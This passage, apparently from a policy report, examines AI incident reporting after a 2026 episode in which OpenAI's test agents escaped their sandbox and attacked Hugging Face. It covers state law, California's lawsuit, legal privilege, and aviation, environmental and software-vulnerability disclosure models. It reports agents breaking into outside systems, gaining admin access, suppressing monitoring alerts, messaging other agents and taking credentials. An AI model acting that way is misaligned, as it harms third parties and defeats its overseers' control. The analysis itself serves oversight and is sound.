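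None of the proposals made since July appears to have become law by early December 2026. OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and SB 53 does not appear to have changed. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, before the attack. From January 2027, developers will face shorter deadlines in two more states, but under the same definition that did not lead to a report in July.

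### How serious an incident should be before a developer must report it

A high reporting threshold has advantages. Companies know roughly what they must report, and officials don't have to search thousands of trivial reports for a serious one. The 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic flagged in its wider search contained only four serious incidents. A rule that required a report for every unexpected action would overwhelm a small state office. Bauer-Kahan also told the August hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have produced.

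But a threshold based on death or massive damage mainly requires reports of incidents that would probably be discovered anyway. If an AI agent shut down a power grid and killed 60 people, investigators and journalists would look for the cause whatever the law required, so the developer would have a strong reason to come forward. A legal duty adds most when outsiders are unlikely to find out, as with the victims in Anthropic's tests or the dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used. Voluntary disclosure is least dependable in those cases, and the harm-based categories exclude nearly all of them. The deception category could cover some, but it requires the most difficult judgement, which the developer makes alone.

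Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the government or the public is likely to learn from a report. Developers might have to report unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to make an event reportable, but neither would be required. They argue that a light reporting duty can cover many kinds of event, and that legislators should reserve narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

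The main objection to a low reporting threshold is that it may discourage testing. Difficult tests, with capable models and few restrictions, are the most likely to produce a reportable event, and they also reveal the most about danger. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that the lesson of the attack was safer testing, "not less testing", but a badly designed reporting rule could lead developers to test less.

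The size of that effect depends on how many reports the law requires and how much each one costs the developer. Suppose a test is worth $1 million to a developer and has a 1% chance of producing a reportable event under a high threshold, or a 10% chance under a low one.

| Cost of each report | Expected reporting cost, high threshold | Expected reporting cost, low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million, because reports become public | $200,000 | $2 million |
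| $200,000, because reports stay confidential | $2,000 | $20,000 |

A low reporting threshold can make a test not worth running if reports are public, but it barely affects the decision if they are confidential. A legislature can therefore lower the threshold substantially without deterring tests, provided that the first report is brief and not automatically made public.

Confidentiality can keep other developers from learning about weaknesses they need to fix. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit in an agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets few of the benefits. They want agencies to share information with officials who can act on it, and to warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate. But the more widely an agency shares reports, the less a developer can trust that they will stay confidential. Removing names offers less protection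 in an industry with a handful of leading companies than in one with thousands.

A legislature can also stop developers from testing less to avoid having to report. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't escape its duties by doing a superficial one. They also favour periodic reports for less urgent events. A company that files every quarter has less reason to treat each test as a possible public relations crisis, and its staff can deal with an incident before they have to explain it fully. For serious events still under way, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and the details later. Regulators could drop types of event from the list of reportable events once developers understood them well.

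The reporting trigger should be something that staff can establish on the first day. They can usually tell from network records and transcripts whether a model reached a system that its developer had not authorised. Deciding whether the model was deceptive, or whether it made a catastrophe materially more likely, may take months. Anthropic knew within two days which companies' systems its models had entered, but it changed its mind about the models' conduct after six weeks of research.

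## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the legal cost of disclosure

California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Three months later the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same intrusion under two much older laws, on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

Bonta filed the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, whose board the Foundation appoints.

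California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI removed its models' safeguards and tested them in an environment they could break out of, despite assuring the public that its testing was strictly controlled. The state also brings a nuisance claim, which governments have traditionally used against polluters and others who interfere with something the public shares. It argues that anyone with an internet-connected computer has to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments.

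### What the state could win

*California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant and court orders on how OpenAI tests and monitors its models. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost, and to give up any profits from the practices at issue.

The total penalty depends more on the number of violations than on the $2,500 for each one. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, probably less than their legal fees. But California courts can count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties, calculated this way, against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing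 of pelvic mesh implants. OpenAI could therefore owe far more for the assurances it gave before July than for the break-ins.

A nuisance order can also be expensive. A California judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion towards making old houses with lead paint safe. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million. The court relied on evidence that the companies had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous, so what OpenAI knew about its models, and when, will matter a great deal.

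OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company's defence relies heavily on its disclosures. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI listed its technical report, the independent report and its notices to affected organisations.

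No court has tested the allegations yet. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer is not due before mid-December.

### Where the evidence came from

Comparing the main allegations with what each party had already published shows how much the state owes to OpenAI itself.

| What California alleges | Main source of the evidence |
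|---|---|
| Agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | Hugging Face's logs, then OpenAI's disclosure |
| Hundreds of agents coordinated the attack | METR and Redwood Research, using OpenAI's records |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before | OpenAI's August report |
| Agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Agents also attacked code databases, websites and foreign government health records | OpenAI and outsiders |
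| Agents used inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts | OpenAI's October report |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office |
| OpenAI promised close control of its tests | OpenAI's earlier public statements |
| OpenAI withheld information from investigators | The state's own dealings with the company |

California's central argument is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and its best evidence is OpenAI's own account of what its staff noticed in May and June. The company conceded that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

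OpenAI's lawyers may find the outside investigators' evidence easier to challenge because the investigators had only six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

### Whether disclosure brought the suit

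A short notice and some press coverage were enough to attract legal attention to OpenAI. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to the company in early August, three weeks before its detailed report. Their letter, from the office of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites news stories by Reuters and Tom's Hardware, and MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that they demanded the company keep everything related to the intrusion. Other developers could conclude from the table that OpenAI supplied the case against itself and that they should publish less, but the order of events only partly supports this.

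Even a short notice helps investigators decide what to ask for. In a subpoena that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined the intrusion partly as all the events described in OpenAI's blog post.

If OpenAI had published nothing more, California would still have had Hugging Face's logs and the work of independent researchers, but not the evidence of early warnings. It could have demanded that evidence. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, by November the state had learned more from OpenAI's voluntary reports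 than from using its legal powers, apart from the admission about the 80 incidents. A court could eventually have forced OpenAI to hand over the rest, but the disclosures made the suit easier and quicker to file.

The state did not sue over them, however. Both claims concern how OpenAI tested its models and what it had promised about safety. Six days after filing, Bonta still described the suit in his newsletter as a response to OpenAI's failure to keep its models secure, as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

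The state criticises OpenAI's disclosures only for leaving too much out. By its count, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control. Rijo points out that the state's press release calls all 80 "cyber incidents", although the complaint describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. The unpublished incidents may be minor, but because OpenAI hadn't described them, the state could present them as a single alarming number. A company that publishes some of its incidents should at least give the total and explain how it chose which to publish.

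Concealing the Hugging Face attack would have been worse for OpenAI, because the state could have accused it of a deliberate cover-up, which is easier to explain to a judge than a broken promise about sandboxes. The Unfair Competition Law requires judges to consider how wilful the misconduct was when setting penalties, so OpenAI may yet benefit from having come forward, although the state has given it no visible credit so far.

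Companies that stay silent can also be sued. On 12 November four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same state law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with examples from news reports about OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also names Google, which does not appear to have reported any intrusion by its models. The groups want court orders, not damages, so being named costs Google relatively little.

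The suit's effect on the decision to report depends on how likely the incident is to be discovered anyway. Suppose a developer expects a state lawsuit to add $100 million to its costs whenever an incident becomes public, whoever reveals it. In the earlier example, reporting would then cost $120 million and exposure after silence $200 million, so reporting would pay only if the chance of discovery were above 60%, up from 20%. OpenAI's chance of discovery was close to 100%, so it should still have reported. At the 3% estimated for Anthropic's first three intrusions, silence would cost an average of $6 million. Reporting would therefore cost $114 million more than silence, compared with $17 million more before the suit.

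### Proving that a company meant to hack

California did not base either claim directly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. One provision covers damage caused recklessly, but the access must still be intentional, so a developer that was merely careless about its sandbox has probably not committed the crime.

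The law does not treat a model as having intent, so a prosecutor would have to show that the people who ran the test had it. As KQED pointed out, OpenAI told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. The strongest argument for intent is that on-call staff saw agents reaching other machines on 27 June and let the evaluation continue, which looks reckless. But those machines were OpenAI's own, and no public evidence shows that anyone at the company wanted or expected an attack on Hugging Face. American courts sometimes attribute the combined knowledge of different employees to their company, but they are more reluctant to construct intent this way.

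At a press conference, Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The laws he sued under make that position easier to defend, because the state can win without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in.

Victims can also sue under the federal hacking law if they lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing a breach. Hugging Face would almost certainly qualify. According to an AI-written summary of California's complaint in *California sued OpenAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the state alleges that Hugging Face's whole security team spent two weeks on repairs. But a victim must still prove intentional access, and the law bars claims over negligent software design. A developer would argue that failing to contain an agent properly is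 negligent design.

California's own hacking law applies to anyone who "knowingly" causes a computer to be accessed without permission, and it sets no minimum loss. Knowledge may be easier to prove than intent. A non-profit law group that sued OpenAI in late September alleged that the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

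The evidence of what a developer knew is usually in its own files, so an honest account of early warnings is the riskiest part of any report. From July 2026 on, other developers running similar tests would also struggle to claim that they could not have foreseen an escape.

### Claims by victims and investors

A victim that can't prove intent can sue for negligence, which requires only that the developer failed to take reasonable care. But California courts rarely let people recover purely financial losses this way. In 2019 the state's supreme court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove local residents away, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. A company whose database an agent had read but not altered might face the same objection, though it would have a better argument if the agent had deleted data.

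The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* notes that Hugging Face's requests for records and computing power were not a lawsuit. Hugging Face could still sue, since the federal hacking law allows two years to do so. Victims that had noticed nothing, like the first two Anthropic contacted, could not have sued until the developer told them who was responsible.

Investors sue over what a company told them rather than over the break-in itself. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main federal rule against misleading investors, but that half-truths can. A listed developer therefore takes a greater legal risk by praising its sandbox while knowing of an escape than by never mentioning the sandbox. A company going public has less freedom to stay silent, because buyers can sue it over required facts missing from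 its registration documents without proving intent to deceive.

A case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, shows how expensive it can be to mislead investors about an incident. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and Google fixed the flaw without announcing it. Alphabet then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw seven months after Google found it. An appeals court let shareholders sue over Alphabet's statement, relying partly on the memo, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million.

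### How lawyers shape a report

Attorney–client privilege keeps confidential communications between a company and its lawyers out of court if they were made to seek or give legal advice. A related rule protects material prepared because a company expects to be sued. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. California can demand an agent's transcripts whatever OpenAI's lawyers do, but it may never see a lawyer-commissioned analysis of why staff let a test continue.

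A company can easily lose the legal protection that keeps an investigation report from its opponents in a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a security firm's report on a data breach to customers who were suing it. The bank had hired the firm before the breach and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. The retailer Target was more successful at protecting its documents in 2015 because it had run two investigations, one for its lawyers and one for the business.

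Companies have learned to write less down after a breach. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) drew on interviews with more than sixty people involved in breach response. It found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who inside the company could see the findings, and increasingly asked for no final report. An AI developer that followed this advice would protect itself in court but make another incident more likely.

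Sharing a privileged analysis with a regulator or an outside evaluator usually ends the privilege, which gives a developer a reason to hand over raw transcripts but withhold its own conclusions. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood Research resembles this. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. A plaintiff would most want answers to those two questions, though no public evidence shows that lawyers set the limits.

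Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code gives companies some protection when they fix what went wrong, because a plaintiff cannot use later safety measures to prove that a defendant was negligent. OpenAI's new rule for pausing runs after a severe alert should not count as an admission that the old procedure was careless. A plaintiff may still be able to use the change for another purpose, such as showing that a safer procedure was possible. California's supreme court has also refused to apply section 1151 to claims that don't depend on fault.

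The rule protects repairs more reliably than explanations of what went wrong. In 1992, a federal appeals court held that the equivalent federal rule did not cover a company's analysis of an accident, even if the analysis led to improvements. For the same reason, OpenAI's concession that it could have responded earlier is probably usable as evidence, because it concerns signs the company already had.

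A plaintiff can quote a company's published report against it, but the company usually can't offer the same report as proof that its own account is true. Each added detail therefore gives opponents more usable evidence than it gives the company. A plaintiff can also call a detail misleading if it turns out to be wrong, as happened with Anthropic's July claims about what its models believed.

A short notice avoids most of this legal risk. It can state which systems a model entered, when, and what the victim should change. The victim could find nearly all of this in its own logs once it knew where to look. A lawyer shortening OpenAI's August report to that length would probably have first removed the on-call team's advice on 27 June that the run did not need to stop. Other developers would then have lost the detail most likely to make them check their own procedures.

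## Aviation and environmental programmes that protect those who report

American pilots send NASA thousands of reports a month, and many of them admit mistakes, whereas a lawyer might cut an engineer's bad decision from an AI developer's public report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, has promised not to seek their names or use their reports against them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowers fines for companies that find, report and fix their own violations, which is closer to Kaplow and Shavell's model.

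### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

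The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and offered to waive most penalties for people who used it, but few did. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this to distrust from an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out what they told it. The FAA then asked NASA to take over, because NASA had aviation researchers and no power to punish anybody. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

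The FAA had offered leniency both before and after the change, so the neutral recipient probably explains much of that rise. Another difference was that pilots' and controllers' organisations had agreed to recommend the new system to their members.

Each report form has a detachable strip with the sender's name and contact details. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, and one may phone the sender to ask for more detail. NASA then deletes anything that could identify the people or companies involved, stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the sender as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of the strip and destroys the original report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

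NASA does not keep reports of accidents or crimes confidential. It sends accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and crime reports to the Justice Department, with the names still attached, and informs the FAA in both cases.

If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller who saw it, it can still investigate and record a finding against the pilot. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these are true:

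- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Under a "should have known" standard, an AI developer that left its transcripts unread for six months could not easily claim that its 10-day period began when someone first opened them.

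NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*, and had received more than 2.3 million in total by April 2026. Two reports can be enough to get a hazard fixed. In a case Eisenbraun describes, a controller at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet on a moonless night and then gave him a new heading. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, so it alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

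The reports can't measure how often something happens. NASA does not verify them, and the FAA warns that they cover only some of the similar events that occur and should not generally be used to determine trends. The annual total fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and was 18% higher in 2023 than in 2014, but neither change shows whether flying became safer. A confidential register of AI incidents would have the same limitation. Developers could use it to learn which sandbox faults to look for, but not which company's models escape most often.

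### What the EPA asks of companies

The EPA's Audit Policy dates from 1995 and applies to companies, which makes it a closer match for AI developers. A civil penalty under US environmental law generally has two parts, one for the gravity of the violation and one to recover whatever the company gained by breaking the law. The EPA waives the gravity part entirely for a company that meets nine conditions:

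- The company found the violation through an audit or another systematic method.
- It did not find it through monitoring that the law already required.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
- It found and disclosed the violation before a regulator would probably have done so, whether from its own inquiries or a tip from a third party.
- It corrected the violation and repaired the damage, usually within 60 days.
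- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
- It had not had the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the past three years, or a pattern of them across several facilities in the past five.
- The violation did not cause serious actual harm, create a possible imminent and substantial danger, or breach an existing order or agreement.
- The company cooperated.

A company that meets every condition except the first still gets 75% off. It can also avoid a recommendation for criminal prosecution if it acted in good faith.

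Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by skipping a required filter, and the gravity penalty would be $1 million. If an inspector catches the violation, the factory pays $1.2 million. If the factory reports the violation itself, it pays $450,000 if it found the violation by chance, and only the $200,000 it had saved if it found it through an audit. With no other costs, reporting is worthwhile when the chance of getting caught is above 38% for a violation found by chance, or above 17% for one found through an audit. The $250,000 difference is a reward for having looked for violations, which partly offsets the reluctance to investigate that Pfaff and Sanchirico described.

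The EPA starts the 21 days as soon as anyone who works for or represents the facility has good objective grounds to suspect a violation, so one team's knowledge can start the period for the whole company. The table applies some of the policy's conditions to two of the July 2026 disclosures, as if an AI regulator had adopted those conditions.

| Condition | Anthropic's first three intrusions | The attack on Hugging Face |
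|---|---|---|
| Systematic search | Yes, a review of 141,006 runs | Doubtful, since staff were responding to an alarm |
| Disclosure within 21 days | Yes, within about a week | Yes for the attack itself, but no if the clock started when staff saw agents online in May |
| Discovery before outsiders | Almost certainly | No, Hugging Face already had the server's name |
| No serious actual harm | Arguable, since one model deleted an account and took credentials | Arguable, since agents broke in to production systems |

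Anthropic would have had a strong claim to full relief and OpenAI a weak one. This is sensible because Anthropic had far less to fear from staying silent. But the discount is a percentage of a fine, and Anthropic does not appear to have faced a fine for the intrusions. A regulator can't reward a developer this way until the law penalises letting a model break into other people's systems.

### When companies report, and whether they improve

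In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), law professor Jodi Short and Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School built a dataset of disclosures to study how enforcement, legal protection, community pressure and facility characteristics affected the decision to report under the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to report if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if the law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed.

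Many companies that carried out audits likewise told the EPA that a main reason was to correct violations before government inspectors found them. The agency carried out more than 14,000 inspections, record reviews and other checks in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*. In the same year it processed 538 self-disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities. No regulator appears to check AI developers' test records in this way, so a lenient policy copied from the EPA would lack much of the pressure that makes companies use the EPA's policy.

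In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a working paper also from 2008, Toffel and Short found that facilities that came forward and committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, on average, and that regulators scrutinised them less. The evidence was strong for facilities with clean records, but they found no sign of either effect at facilities with more troubled records. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that companies that reported violations went on to comply better, so the lighter scrutiny seemed warranted.

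These results support using a self-report as a signal, but they don't prove that reporting improves a company. Well-run companies may be more likely both to report and to improve. The 2008 result is also a reason not to relax scrutiny of every developer that discloses something. An honest report from a developer with few previous incidents is better evidence of good control than yet another report from a developer that keeps losing control of its agents.

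The violations that companies report also tend to be minor. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico found that self-reported violations were more likely to involve paperwork, and less likely to involve emissions, than those the EPA had found itself. This is mainly evidence that companies will admit to minor mistakes, though a missing list of stored chemicals can matter in a fire. A similar programme for AI could collect many reports of models evading web filters and few of models getting into hospital computer systems.

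### Confidential channels for AI incidents

Some confidential channels for AI incidents already exist, but none of them combines NASA's neutrality with the FAA's promise of leniency.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to Cal OES under SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incidents |
| Reports to the EU's AI Office | In force | Serious incidents |
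| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Signed by March 2025 | Threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, shared among members |
| US information-sharing centre for AI | Proposed by the White House in July 2025 | Security threats to critical infrastructure |
| Anonymous reports to a trusted third party | Proposed by Avin and colleagues in 2021 | AI incidents in general |
| White House disclosure process | Ordered in October 2026, with no published rules apparent | Incidents involving developers' models |

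Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information with one another. A test environment with an open route to the internet would seem to count as a vulnerability under that agreement.

Nothing in the public record of the 2026 incidents suggests that anyone used the forum to warn other members. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Irregular alerted OpenAI and Meta. If OpenAI had told the other members in late May that its agents were getting online, Anthropic could have begun its search about eight weeks earlier. The airline whose crew avoided hitting the mountain in 1974 had also shared its warning only within the company.

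Members have reason to withhold information because they compete for the same customers and a plaintiff can demand whatever one company writes to another. Discussing safety problems could also lead rivals to discuss release dates, which might break competition law. Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they exchange technical signs of a cyberattack. But it let the law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so companies have reason to doubt how long such protection will last.

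A centre run by the government could pass on the technical facts without letting competitors talk directly. The White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The plan focused on threats to critical infrastructure, such as attacks on power companies that use AI, and there is no public evidence that such a centre takes reports from developers about their own models. The disclosure process that the White House announced in October 2026 might take such reports, but the White House has not publicly offered developers any protection in return.

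NASA's role would suit a public body that has technical expertise and no power to punish. The UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US Commerce Department, both fit that description. They depend on developers' cooperation for access to models, which would give them a reason to keep their promises. This dependence might also make them reluctant to issue a warning that a developer disliked.

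### Where aviation is a poor guide

The FAA's waiver is valuable to a pilot because the FAA controls most of what the pilot fears. An AI developer has more to fear from customers, courts and the press. If fines made up only $2 million of the $20 million cost of reporting in the earlier example, waiving them would lower the threshold for reporting from 20% to 18%. State attorneys general and victims can each bring their own claims, so an American agency could promise leniency only for itself unless Congress passed a law that bound the others.

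Removing names also protects pilots much better than it would protect AI developers. A report of a plane that strayed from its assigned altitude could have come from any of thousands of crews, but a report that 700 agents had attacked a software platform would identify OpenAI. Destroying the report would add little protection, because the developer would still hold the transcripts and a court could order it to produce them.

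The small number of AI incidents is less of a problem than it appears. NASA receives more reports in a day than the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has counted in total, and analysts would struggle to find subtle patterns in so few cases. But two reports were enough to identify the Las Vegas hazard, and the AI incidents of 2026 had more in common than their variety suggests. For example, one fault in Irregular's tests affected several developers. A neutral body that had received two reports of this fault could have warned Irregular's other clients without saying who had reported it.

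Aviation's system may transfer best to reports by individual employees. The on-call staff who saw OpenAI's agents misbehaving on 27 June were in roughly the position of a pilot who had just had a narrow escape. They might have told a neutral body things that their company would not. An evaluator's staff, whom SB 53 does not protect, might do the same. A law would have to override their confidentiality agreements, and even then an employer might guess who wrote a report if only five people could have written it.

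The system's exclusions would also limit its usefulness for AI. NASA removes the names from reports of near misses, but passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached. Under similar rules, a developer could report in confidence that an agent had attacked an internal package server or left messages for other agents, but it would get no protection for reporting an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Reporting the minor events would still be useful because they came first, and a warning about them in May would have reached other developers well before the July attack.

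### Whether immunity excuses negligence

Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in 1979, objected that the waiver let violators escape punishment even when others had seen the offence. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but the waiver had prevented another 116. At least one airline had handed out blank forms and told its pilots to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond wanted to keep the reports anonymous and abolish the waiver.

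According to Eisenbraun, John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that by his calculation about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. Supporters of the waiver also pointed to the FAA's earlier scheme for reporting near collisions, which began in 1968. After about a year the agency withdrew immunity, reports fell sharply, and it abandoned the scheme. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the FAA itself received those reports, so pilots without immunity would have been confessing directly to the agency that could punish them.

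The two sides compromised. From July 1979, a report protected only the person who filed it, rather than everyone involved in the incident. The FAA could also finish its investigation and record a violation, and a pilot with a violation on record lost the protection for later ones. NASA received just over 5,000 reports a year before the change and now receives about twenty times as many. More people fly today and filing is easier, but the narrower waiver clearly did not stop people from reporting.

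Reynard, who directed the system at NASA, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* why it could survive. He distinguishes "use immunity", which stops the authorities from using a report against the person who filed it, from "transactional immunity", which spares that person punishment for the event itself. He thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but considered use immunity essential. A negligent pilot who has only use immunity can still lose a licence if the evidence comes from another source.

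A legislature could apply the same distinction to AI by keeping a developer's report to a neutral body out of court while leaving the developer liable for the intrusion, as CIRCIA would do for cyberattacks. However, AI developers need narrower protection than pilots, covering the report and its drafts but not the transcripts. The FAA may not use a pilot's report or any information derived from it, but it still has witnesses and radar records. After an AI incident, nearly all the evidence may be in the developer's own files. If the law protected everything that investigators found because of a report, a company in Anthropic's position could report first and become almost impossible to sue.

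Protection this narrow would persuade few companies to reveal an incident they would otherwise hide, since most of the legal risk would remain. It would do more to improve the quality of reports. For example, a developer that had already decided to notify a victim could also tell the neutral body that its staff had seen warnings and let the test continue, without giving a plaintiff a written admission.

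Some proposals would also protect conduct. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from civil suits over errors their products make when used by professionals such as doctors, provided that the developers publish technical documents about their models and keep them up to date. The protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it was not written for agents that break into other people's systems.

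Aviation has also tried protecting companies that report. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* describes a separate FAA programme that lets airlines avoid penalties by disclosing violations before inspectors detect them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used it to report that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An airline was supposed to stop a violation as soon as it found one, but Southwest kept flying the planes for days with an FAA supervisor's permission. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

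An AI programme could reduce that risk by withdrawing protection from any developer that resumes a test before fixing what went wrong. When OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations after the July 2026 outage, agents found another way to reach the internet within about a day.

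## How software vulnerabilities are disclosed

On 6 July 2026, the day before it restarted those evaluations, OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw that agents had used to take over OpenAI's package server. OpenAI was following coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a custom under which whoever finds a security flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then makes the flaw public. The custom works largely without a regulator, even though companies dislike being told that their products are insecure.

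### From private report to publication

Whoever finds a flaw writes to the software maker's security team and explains how to reproduce it. The maker confirms the flaw, judges how much damage an attacker could do with it, and writes and tests a fix. When customers can install the fix, the maker publishes a notice. The finder often publishes the technical details later.

The notice normally includes an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. MITRE, the non-profit that manages the system, lets many companies, including JFrog, assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. OpenAI assigns identifiers for software it distributes, but generally not for problems on its own servers.

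A deadline stops the maker from postponing the fix indefinitely. The *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix is released, so that users have time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the maker asks for an extension and can deliver the fix within another 14 days.

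A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it. Keeping such a flaw secret for longer leaves users exposed to attacks that are already happening, so Project Zero shortens its disclosure deadline for zero-days to seven days, with a grace period of up to three days.

Finders who can't get an answer from a software maker, or would rather not contact it directly, can go to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which the US government set up in 1988 after a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers. CERT/CC finds the right contacts, passes messages between the parties and helps settle disputes. It normally publishes the vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, but it may move the date if attackers are already using the flaw or if the fix requires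 changing a technical standard.

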